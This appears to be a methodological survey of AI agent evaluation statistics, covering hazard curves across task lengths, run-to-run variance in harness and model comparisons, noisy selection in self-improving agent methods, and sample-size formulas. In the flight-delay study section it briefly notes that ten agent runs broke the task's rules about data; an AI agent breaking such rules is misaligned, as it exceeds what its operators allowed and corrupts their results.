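Each task in METR's data has only one length, so the eight-hour tasks are different tasks from the one-hour tasks. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such data can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

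An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent's half-life is eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, and the hazard for each kind of task is constant.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Average loss per hour since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 29% |
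| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 10% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 0.002% | 12.5% | 8% |

(The first row counts from 100% success at zero hours.) The agent's chance of success falls by about 8% per hour on easy tasks and 50% per hour on hard tasks throughout. The average falls by 29% in the first hour but by only 8% per hour by the end, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. A benchmark that reports only the average would therefore make the agent seem to become more reliable the longer it worked.

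Zhao proves that this is possible for any Weibull curve with κ at or below 1, and for any curve of the kind Kwa and colleagues fitted if β is at or below 1. Even a hazard that rises within every task can produce such a curve if the tasks differ enough. β is at or below 1 exactly when the 50% horizon is at least four times as long as the 80% horizon, so the measured ratios of four to six meet the condition. Hamilton's result therefore does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, and the constant hazard that Ord gave up could still be right for each individual task.

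### What repeated trials and step records can show

Repeated trials of the same task provide some of the missing information. In the invented example, the chance that two trials of a four-hour task both succeed is 0.71², or 50%, if the task is easy, and 0.06², or 0.4%, if it is hard. The average is 25%, the same as the success rate for a single trial of an eight-hour task. The two rates match because, with a constant hazard, two four-hour trials carry the same total risk as one eight-hour trial. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for the mix.

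If the hazard fell within each task, an agent that got through the first four hours of an eight-hour task would be less likely to fail in the last four than on a new four-hour task. Two successes in a row at four hours would then be as likely as one success on a task longer than eight hours. If the hazard rose, the matching task would be shorter than eight hours. An evaluator can therefore tell whether the hazard rises or falls by comparing the rate of two successes in a row with the single-trial success rates at different task lengths.

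Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no model whose hazard clearly declined. In the older data set, the five strongest models appeared to have a rising hazard. In the newer data set, nine of the ten strongest models appeared to have one in the main analysis, but none did when the analysis included only tasks with measured human times.

The method assumes that the trials of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also assumes that the first four hours of an eight-hour task are as hard as a four-hour task on its own, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. You usually can't tell from pass-or-fail results whether this last assumption is false, because if long tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, just as it would if the hazard rose during the task.

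To test the prefix assumption, an evaluator has to record whether each trial is still correct at a fixed checkpoint and should ideally run the same task at two lengths. Zhao did this with an arithmetic exercise. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies its current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. The 24-step version is identical to the first half of the 48-step version.

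The first experiment ran the small model Qwen3-8B on 100 such exercises, eight times each at each length. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 trials when the exercise ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48, so the same steps were harder because they were part of a longer task. Three further experiments gave the same result, including one with a model from another developer. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens.

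These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail. They used small models with no tools or environment, so they don't show that it fails for agents. A long programming task might begin with a larger codebase to read, which would have a similar effect, or it might begin just like a short one.

Evaluators can also use step records to see how the hazard changes within trials of a single length, without the prefix assumption. If the hazard is constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual chance of getting all 48 right was about 50 percentage points lower than that square, so the second half was riskier than the first for at least some of the exercises. Such a result applies only to the trial length the evaluator measured.

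In Wang and colleagues' model, a contaminated trial can still succeed, so an evaluator who counted every contaminated trial as a failure would overstate the hazard. For agents that can recover, a useful checkpoint would have to measure whether the agent can still complete the task, not just record its first error. Judging whether an agent can still succeed is much harder than checking whether a number is correct.

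### Success and duration across 396 tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, directly compared agents on short and long tasks. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four equal groups by how long each task would take a person. They ran ten open models three times on each task. The table shows the ten models' average success rate in the simpler of two harnesses.

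| Estimated human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Success fell by about 24 points overall, but the longest tasks were no harder on average than those in the next-longest group, and for some models they were clearly easier. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, completed 37.4% of the 30-to-120-minute tasks and 54.5% of the longest ones. Each group contains different tasks, so we would expect this if the tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length.

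The effect of task length depended heavily on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, the average partial score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps it requires. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

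Even the longest tasks in this study are therefore short compared with trajectories of hundreds of steps. The harness also stopped a trial if it reached a step limit, if it used more than 120,000 input tokens, or if the agent kept repeating the same call. Khanal and colleagues give the step limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another, and they estimated that the longest tasks could need 60 steps. Long tasks are more likely to hit these limits, so part of the decline may come from the harness rather than from the agents' mistakes.

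Three trials per task are enough to estimate an average over 99 tasks to within about 10 points, but they give little information about any single task.

Khanal and colleagues conclude, unconvincingly, that success falls faster with length than p^N predicts and that positively correlated errors are the cause. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as the shortest ones, so they predict a model's success rate on them by raising its rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this prediction is 33%, well above the actual 22%, but it is too low for eight of the ten models. Positively correlated errors cluster in the same trials, which tends to raise the chance of an error-free trial when the average error rate stays the same.

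The study also reports that as tasks get longer, outcomes vary more for strong models and less for weak ones. For DeepSeek V3, the variance was 2.5 times as high on the two longer groups of tasks as on the two shorter ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.26 times as high. The success rates alone explain most of this. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% to 83%, which gives a ratio of 2.2 under the variance formula p(1 − p), and Llama's fell from 18% to 5%, which gives 0.3. The results are therefore weak evidence that length itself makes outcomes less predictable.

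Rankings on short tasks did not always hold on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks (74.7% and 75.8%), but on the longest tasks Llama completed 54.5% and Qwen 34.3%. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the short-task scores would have been little help in choosing between these two models for long tasks.

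## Why are A/B comparisons of agents hard to interpret?

Suppose an experimenter replaces the model inside an agent, runs each version a few times, and finds that the new one scores higher. The new model may be better, or its runs may have been lucky. The gain may also exist only in this harness or on this task, or the company that hosts the models may have changed something between the two tests. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter first needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

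### Fifty-two runs of the same agent

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this variation on one machine-learning task. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight facts such as the carrier, route and departure time. It edits the program to improve the predictions and can run up to 40 experiments, which it scores on 100,000 flights from 2006. The researchers then score the final program on a million other flights from 2006 that the agent never sees.

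The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a program gives two late flights risks of 90% and 40%, and two punctual flights risks of 60% and 20%. The late flight has the higher risk in three of the four possible pairs, so the program's AUC is 0.75. The agents started from a program that scored 0.7148.

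The study has 584 runs in three parts. In the first, six harnesses ran with six hosted models, three times each. In the second, three of the harnesses ran with two of the models, 52 times per combination. In the third, the same three harnesses ran with a larger model, also 52 times each. The table shows the results of the second part, excluding ten runs that broke the task's rules about data.

| Harness and model | Average AUC | Standard deviation between runs |
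|---|---|---|
| PI, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 |
| PI, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 |

The best and worst average scores differ by 0.0095, which is less than the median standard deviation of a single agent's scores across runs (0.0107). Almost all of this variation between runs comes from real differences in the quality of the programs the agents delivered. Scoring errors are too small to explain it, since a test on a million flights is accurate to about 0.0005 and retraining the same program changes its score by about 0.0002.

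Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how often a small comparison goes wrong. For pairs of agents with the same model, they compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one agent with the average of every possible set of three from the other. The weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair, while a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

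A short formula gives similar figures. If both arms have standard deviation s and their true averages differ by Δ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has standard deviation s√(2/n). The weaker arm then has the higher average with probability about Φ(−(Δ/s)√(n/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

| True gap, in standard deviations | 1 run per arm | 3 runs per arm | 10 runs per arm |
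|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 38% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 27% | 13% |
| 1 | 24% | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% | almost 0% |

The widest gap between two harnesses with the same model was 0.0053, or about half a standard deviation. For a gap of that size, the formula gives an error rate of 27% with three runs, close to the lowest rate in the study.

When a comparison includes more than two agents, chance also widens the gap between the best and the worst. In the first part of the study, each of six harnesses ran three times with each of six models. For four of the models, the best harness's average beat the worst's by 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between the best and worst run of a single harness. Six identical harnesses would produce a ratio of about 0.9, so most of these apparent rankings could be chance. The ratios for the other two models were 1.9 and 3.0, in each case because one harness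 used little of its computing budget, a problem large enough to show up in three runs.

### What a larger model added

In the third part, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3, and the average AUC across the three harnesses rose by 0.0091 (95% confidence interval 0.0066 to 0.0115). Luck is an implausible explanation, because the gain is 7.1 times its standard error, the uncertainty in the measured difference. More runs shrink the standard error but not the variation between runs, so a gain can be almost certain and still be small compared with that variation. If an experimenter had run each model once, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

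The gain also depended on the harness. It was 0.0152 in PI, 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode, so an experiment that used only PI would have found more than twice the gain of one that used only Hermes or OpenCode. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one setting depends on another, and they estimate it by subtracting one gain from the other. The difference between PI and OpenCode is 0.0097, or 3.3 standard errors. Interactions are hard to measure because the difference between two gains combines the errors of four averages. With the same runs, its standard error is twice that of the average gain across the two harnesses.

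The evidence for this interaction is weaker than 3.3 standard errors would normally be. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed the pattern only after seeing the data. They found a similar pattern when they compared GLM-5.3 Flash with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, where PI again gained the most and rose from last place to first. But both comparisons use the same 52 runs of PI with GLM-5.3 Flash as their baseline. If those runs were somewhat unlucky, PI's gain would look too large in both comparisons.

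Some of the gains were also specific to the data. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the final test used flights from the same year. When the researchers ran the programs on a million flights from 2007, the average improvement over the original program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and the larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027. PI's extra gain over OpenCode fell to 0.0023, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. These results all come from a single task, so other tasks could produce different gains or a different ranking of harnesses.

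A change in the hosted service remains a possible, though unlikely, explanation. Companies that host models can change their software, server load or request routing without telling users. The smaller model ran on September 15 and 16 and the larger model on September 16 and 17, so a change between the two sets of runs would look like an effect of model size. The larger model's average was the same in the first and second halves of its runs, but this can't rule out a change before those runs began. The first part of the study is more informative, because both models ran on the same day. The gain there was 0.0075, which supports the main result, but with eight or nine runs per model it was only 1.7 standard errors. Alternating between the two models throughout the test would have exposed both to any change.

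### Settings that alter each other's effects

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* to measure interactions between settings. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that estimates a galaxy's redshift from images. Runs averaged 20 to 41 steps, depending on the task. The researchers varied five settings: how much information the agent received about the specialist model, whether it reasoned in writing, how strongly the prompt asked it to check its answer, its time limit, and the size of the language model. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. An experimenter who varies one setting while holding the others fixed can't see whether its effect depends on the others.

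On three of the tasks, the specialist model outperforms the language model alone, and the score is the share of that gap that the agent closes. With a time limit of 20 minutes instead of five, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.067, while the largest model's rose by 0.025. An A/B comparison of the two limits could therefore support opposite decisions, depending on which model is tested.

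However, an agent that ran out of time received no score, and in 42% of the configurations the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. A longer limit lets more runs finish, and if the additional runs score lower than the rest, they pull the average down even though no run has become worse. When Wiedmann and colleagues kept only configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit, the smallest model's decline disappeared (0.81 with five minutes and 0.82 with 20). Much of the apparent harm may therefore have come from changes in which runs were scored.

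The evidence is stronger for an interaction between information and model size, which was the largest interaction on two of the three tasks. The setting with the largest effect on the score also depended on the model family. It was information for the Qwen models in the main experiments and the time limit for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who used the Qwen results to tune an agent based on Claude might work on the wrong setting.

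### Two sources of variation when agents improve themselves

Some developers automate A/B comparisons to improve their agents. A language model proposes a change to the agent's instructions or code, a program tests the changed agent, and the change stays if the score goes up. The next round starts from the new version. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies seven methods that work roughly this way. They revise prompts, stored memories, skills (written instructions for a type of task) or the harness, but leave the model unchanged. The paper uses the term "artifact" for whatever a method produces.

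They ran each method from scratch at least eight times for each model and benchmark they tested it on, for a total of 1,030 independent runs across six models and four benchmarks. They then tested each finished artifact eight to 16 times on tasks the method had not used. Three of the benchmarks capped the text-based agents at 24 to 50 steps or tool calls per task, and the fourth, Terminal-Bench 2.1, set time limits.

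This design separates two sources of variation. If the same artifact scores differently when tested again, the difference is evaluation noise, with a variance of σ². If artifacts from separate runs of a method differ in their average scores, even after allowing for that noise, the method produces better artifacts in some runs than in others. The variance of their true quality is τ². For one run of a method, tested M times, the variance of the average score is

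τ² + σ²/M

Repeated testing reduces only the second part, σ. On Terminal-Bench with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the prompt-writing method GEPA had a τ of 6.0 percentage points and a σ of 3.6. Its score had a standard deviation of 7.0 points after one test, and 16 tests would reduce that only to 6.1. For Trace2Skill, a method that writes skills, τ was about zero and σ was 4.0, so 16 tests would reduce the standard deviation from 4.0 points to 1.0.

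Which variance matters depends on the decision. A team deciding whether to use a finished prompt faces only evaluation noise, because the prompt is fixed. A team comparing methods for writing prompts also faces variation among the prompts each method produces, so it has to run each method several times. In the flight study, the agents produced programs, and retesting a program gave almost the same score, so nearly all the variation came from differences between the programs. Testing a prompt is noisier because it requires new agent runs, which also vary.

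Published comparisons of these methods mostly ignore both sources. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers. The new method typically beat its strongest competitor by 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run of the method.

The researchers tested how often such comparisons identify the best method. They drew one run and one test at random for each of four text-based methods, then checked whether the top scorer also had the best average over all runs and tests. It did in 73% of draws on ALFWorld, 67% on SpreadsheetBench, 51% on OfficeQA and 33% on Terminal-Bench. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

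The figure for Terminal-Bench is low partly because of noise and partly because the methods performed similarly. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best method improved on the original agent by only 1.0 point. Choosing the wrong one of several nearly equal methods makes little difference, but a ranking based on such results provides almost no evidence of which method is better.

### Why the best of many noisy results looks too good

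Within each run, a method also has to decide which of its proposals to keep. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 100 skills on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They ran each skill at least eight times per task, gave the selection rule only the first result, and used the remaining runs to estimate the skill's true quality. A rule based on the score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. The rules built into GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, a skill-writing method, used two results per skill and were right 48.6% of the time. A model judge given the whole trajectory, but not whether it had passed, was right 45.4% to 49.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers asked.

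Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose one skill succeeds in 60% of trials on a task and another in 50%. After one trial each, there is a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) that only the better skill has passed and a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that only the worse one has. In the other 50% of cases they tie, and a coin toss decides. The better skill is therefore chosen 55% of the time, which is half plus half the difference between the success rates. No rule based on a single pass or fail per skill could do much better than chance unless the skills were very different. The judges' poor results are more informative, because a trajectory contains far more information than a pass or fail. But Zeng and colleagues used only one judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger one might do better.

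The methods test each proposal on several tasks. On Terminal-Bench they used 18, compared with 53 for the final test. Evaluation noise was about 4 points on the 53 tasks, so it should be about 7 points on 18 if the tasks are similar. A proposal that is truly 3 points better would then score higher than the current version only about 62% of the time.

Choosing the proposal with the highest score also tends to overstate how good it is. Each score is the proposal's true quality plus some error, and the error in the highest score is likely to be favorable, so that score will probably drop in a second test. If all the proposals are equally good, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, the best of five is 1.16 too high, and the best of 100 is 2.51 too high. With a standard deviation of 7 points, the best of five scores would be about 8 points too high on average.

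Zeng and colleagues observed an effect of this size. They retested every version from eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, with two models, on the same 18 tasks, using eight trials per task instead of one. The agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points according to the scores the methods had used, but in the retests the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

Separate runs of a method also diverge, even though they all start from the same artifact. By the last round, the true quality of their artifacts had a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points. This is path dependence on a larger scale, since a lucky score in one round determines what the next round builds on.

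Zeng and colleagues argue that the methods did propose something useful, even though the gains vanished. They tested another set of 100 skills 16 times on each of ten tasks, and the average success rate was 49.2%. When they chose the best skill for each task, the estimated rate rose to 61.8%, but the same calculation on simulated skills of equal quality gave 58.4%. Luck in choosing the highest estimates therefore accounts for about nine points of the rise, and real differences between skills for about three.

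They also report that the best single skill reached 57.5% over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. That figure is less convincing because, with 160 trials per skill, chance alone can give each score a standard deviation of up to 4 points. The highest of 100 equally good skills could therefore be as much as 10 points above the average.

A more direct test is to reduce the noise and see whether the agents get better. When SkillOpt-Lite averaged 16 trials per task before accepting a change, instead of using one, the average final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best artifact's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. Each final score comes from 32 new trials per task, so evaluation noise can explain little of the improvement. Single trials did worse partly because an ordinary version would sometimes get a very high score by luck. Later versions then had to beat that score, and the run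 stalled within four rounds. Averaging avoids this, but it requires 16 times as many trials.

### A/B tests on real users

Developers can also compare agents in real use by randomly assigning users or conversations to each arm over the same period, so that a change in the hosted service affects both arms. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, did this with the coding agent OpenHands, in more than 36,000 sessions with about 15,000 users. They measured outcomes with a rating of one to five stars, which users could give each time the agent stopped work.

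Estimated user ratings were 5.9% higher for Claude Sonnet 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower for GPT-5 than for Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by 3.1%. Summarizing the history after 80 steps instead of 120 made no significant difference. These estimates combine real ratings with predicted ones, because users rated only about 5% of sessions. With real ratings alone (150 per arm), the 95% interval for the difference between the two Claude models ran from −4.0% to 11.8%, so those ratings did not show which model was better.

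To narrow the interval, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded its code to the shared repository. For each arm, they adjusted the average real rating by the difference between the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions. The interval for the two Claude models shrank to 2.0–8.1%.

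This interval is probably too narrow. If predictions have a correlation of r with the real ratings, this method can at best reduce the interval to √(1 − r²) of its original width. The best predictor had a correlation of 0.29, which allows a reduction of at most about 4%, but the reported reduction averaged almost 40%. One possible cause is that the same ratings were in the model's training data, which would make its predictions look more accurate than they are.

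User ratings also differed from benchmark results. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding-related benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching task types. Some of these comparisons rest on only a few dozen ratings, so the difference on any one task type could be noise.

The company behind the code editor Cursor measures outcomes without relying on ratings. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's project after a fixed time. A language model also reads users' replies to judge whether the users were satisfied. In one live test, a more expensive model for summarizing the agent's history made a negligible difference to quality, so the company dropped the change.

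*Improving agent with semantic search* (Cursor, 2025) reports another test, in which both groups used the same model but only one group's agent could search code by meaning as well as by exact text. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code with semantic search, and 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. An average over all users can therefore hide a larger effect on some of them. But if an experimenter looks at many subgroups and reports the one with the largest effect, that estimate will tend to be too high, just as the best of many noisy scores tends to be.

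Even a sound result from such a test applies only to the alternatives it compared. The 2025 test compared semantic search with older text-search tools. In a reply in the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, the company later said that its agents now rely on a faster text search and that it no longer builds the index for semantic search.

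## How many independent trials does a reliable comparison need?

A standard formula gives the number of trials each arm needs, based on the spread of the results and the smallest difference the experimenter wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues derive it in an appendix.

Suppose each of the two arms gets n independent trials, and the results of individual trials have a standard deviation of sd. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of sd√(2/n). The experimenter calls a difference real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the arms are equally good, chance produces such a difference in 5% of experiments.

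Now suppose the true difference is Δ. Measured differences vary around Δ with the same standard error, and the experimenter wants 80% of them to pass the threshold. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point that is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The threshold must therefore be 0.84 standard errors below Δ, so that Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × sd√(2/n). Solving for n gives

n = 2 (z_α/2 + z_β)² sd² / Δ²

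Here α is the accepted rate of false alarms (5%) and β is the accepted chance of missing a real difference (20%, for a power of 80%). A standard normal variable exceeds z_α/2, or 1.96, with probability α/2, and exceeds z_β, or 0.84, with probability β. The formula uses half of α because a false alarm can favor either arm. With these values, 2 × 2.8² is about 15.7, which gives the shorthand that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use:

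n ≈ 16 sd² / Δ²

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of trials needed, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 benchmark runs per arm, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Stricter standards also require more runs. For the 2-point difference, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate 14 runs per arm if the accepted rate of false alarms is 1%, and 15 for a power of 95% at the usual 5% rate.

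The experimenter has to choose Δ before seeing the results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend using the smallest difference that would change a decision. An experimenter who plans around a gap chosen because it looked large will probably run too few trials.

The standard deviation is also uncertain. If ten benchmark runs give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its 95% confidence interval is about 1.0 to 2.7 points, so the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference could be from 5 to 30.

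### One long task that passes or fails

On a single task with a pass-or-fail result, each arm's variance is p(1 − p), where p is its success rate. For arms with success rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 50% against 60%, the two variances are 0.25 and 0.24, and n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385.

| True success rates | Trials per arm |
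|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 90% | 17 |

These numbers are large because a pass or fail carries little information. At a success rate of 50%, the standard deviation of one trial is 50 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is a fifth of a standard deviation. In the flight-delay study, where each trial produced a continuous score, the larger model's gain was almost 0.9 standard deviations, and 21 trials per arm would have been enough to detect it.

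About 4/Δ² trials per arm are enough to detect a gap of Δ in pass-or-fail results at any task length, because the variance of such a result is never more than 0.25. A 10-point gap therefore needs about 400 trials per arm at most. Variance has no fixed limit for scores such as the money an agent makes in a simulated business, and it can become far larger as trials get longer. Experimenters working with trajectories of hundreds of steps therefore need to measure their own standard deviations.

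### These tasks, or tasks like these?

A benchmark comparison can test which agent is better on the benchmark's own tasks, or which is better on similar tasks. The first is enough for a company that runs the same ten jobs every night. Most people who choose an agent care about the second, because they will give it new work.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variance involved. Let b be the variance of the true success rate between tasks, and w the average variance of a single trial within a task. For an average over N tasks with m trials each, the variance is

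- w / (Nm) for these tasks
- b / N + w / (Nm) for tasks like these

In the invented table in the first section, the agent attempted five tasks four times each and passed 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the trials, respectively. These results give w ≈ 0.167 and b ≈ 0.115. The overall success rate is 50%. As an estimate of the agent's success rate on these five tasks, it has a standard error of √(0.167/20), or about 9 percentage points. As an estimate of the agent's success rate on similar tasks, it has a standard error of √(0.115/5 + 0.167/20), or about 18 points.

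More trials per task reduce only the w/m term of the variance. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so b = 1/12 and w = 1/6. Running two trials per task instead of one then cuts the total variance by a third, four trials cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. Once w/m is much smaller than b, the experimenter needs new tasks rather than more trials per task.

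*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* shows how soon this happens for a real agent. A small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in one session and succeeded in about 19.5% of the 512 trials. Its results on most tasks were the same every time, so the score's run-to-run standard deviation was only 1.01 percentage points. A binomial formula, which treats the 512 trials as independent with the same success rate, gives 1.75 points. That overstates the uncertainty in the agent's score on these tasks but understates the uncertainty in its score on similar tasks. The following values, calculated from the study's figures, show the difference.

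| Design | Standard error for tasks like these |
|---|---|
| 128 tasks, 1 trial each | 3.5 points |
| 128 tasks, 4 trials each | 3.0 points |
| 128 tasks, unlimited trials | 2.9 points |
| 512 tasks, 1 trial each | 1.75 points |

With 512 trials available, one trial on each of 512 tasks would be much more informative about performance on new tasks than four trials on each of 128. For tasks like these, one trial per task generally gives the smallest error if the total number of trials is fixed and adding tasks requires no extra resources. Repeats are useful when suitable tasks are scarce, or when the experimenter wants to know how reliable the agent is on each task.

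Published error bars often reflect only how much a score varies between runs on the same tasks. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design problems, three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same 26 tasks gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the model's average score. The interval is narrow partly because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Some differences are too small to distinguish from chance even on the narrower question. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can improve themselves, one agent's average score rose from 0.5053 ± 0.0058 to 0.5090 ± 0.0035, where the ± figures are standard errors from repeated runs of the same tasks. The gain of 0.0037 is about half its standard error.

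The formula for tasks like these assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of some larger set. Miller states this assumption, but few benchmarks meet it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, draws on 12 open-source Python projects, so even a correct calculation is a poor guide to an agent's performance on a company's Java code. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves that if models rank differently on different benchmarks, adding tasks to one benchmark can't remove that source of error. Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks can reduce it if the benchmarks are about equally informative.

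### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the experimenter can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others for both agents. Suppose two agents have the following success rates, measured over so many trials that sampling error is negligible.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
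|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 2 | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 4 | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 10 |

Each agent's success rates have a standard deviation of about 31 points across the tasks. If the experimenter treats the two columns as separate samples, the 10-point advantage has a standard error of √((31.6² + 30.4²)/5), or about 20 points, and looks like noise. But the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation of only 5 points, so the paired standard error is 5/√5, or 2.2 points, which is good evidence that Agent B is better on tasks like these.

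Miller's formula for the number of tasks in a paired comparison is

N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + w_A/m_A + w_B/m_B) / Δ²

where ω² is the variance of the true differences between tasks, and the other symbols are as before for agents A and B. If the two agents find the same tasks hard, ω² is small and the comparison needs fewer tasks.

In one example, Miller calculates that 969 tasks are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 and no variation between trials. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω². These assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so the correct answer is 727 tasks.

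With the same corrected value and 198 tasks, one trial per task lets an experimenter detect a difference as small as 12.9 points. Ten trials per task lower this to 6.8 points, but even unlimited trials could not lower it below 5.7. As before, the within-task variance is 1/6 for each agent.

Pairing helps less when the comparison is only about these fixed tasks. Their difficulty is the same in every benchmark run, so it does not contribute to the run-to-run standard deviation. The estimate that a 2-point difference requires 9 benchmark runs already assumes that both agents attempt the same 500 tasks.

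### Related tasks and intraclass correlation

Tasks that share a source, such as a codebase, often succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, and it is 0 if the grouping makes no difference and 1 if all members of a group have the same result. With g tasks in each group, the variance of the average is larger than for unrelated tasks by a factor called the design effect:

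1 + (g − 1)ρ

For example, suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, five from each of four codebases, with an intraclass correlation of 0.25. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25, or 2, so the 20 tasks provide only as much information as ten independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect in the results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The typical intraclass correlation for tasks from the same repository was only 0.034, and much of that came from differences in difficulty. But even a small correlation matters when groups are large, and forty tasks from two repositories were only about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

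The effect was much stronger in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, many of them variants of the same template. The intraclass correlation there was 0.74. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

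The usual remedy is clustered standard errors, which allow for the correlation within groups. They work badly with only a few groups, because the sample then contains little information about how groups differ. Qiu tested a related method that resamples whole repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the method's intervals never contained the true score. Qiu therefore recommends estimating ρ from the results of earlier systems and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On SWE-bench Verified, three earlier systems were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new one, though the correlation varied considerably between systems.

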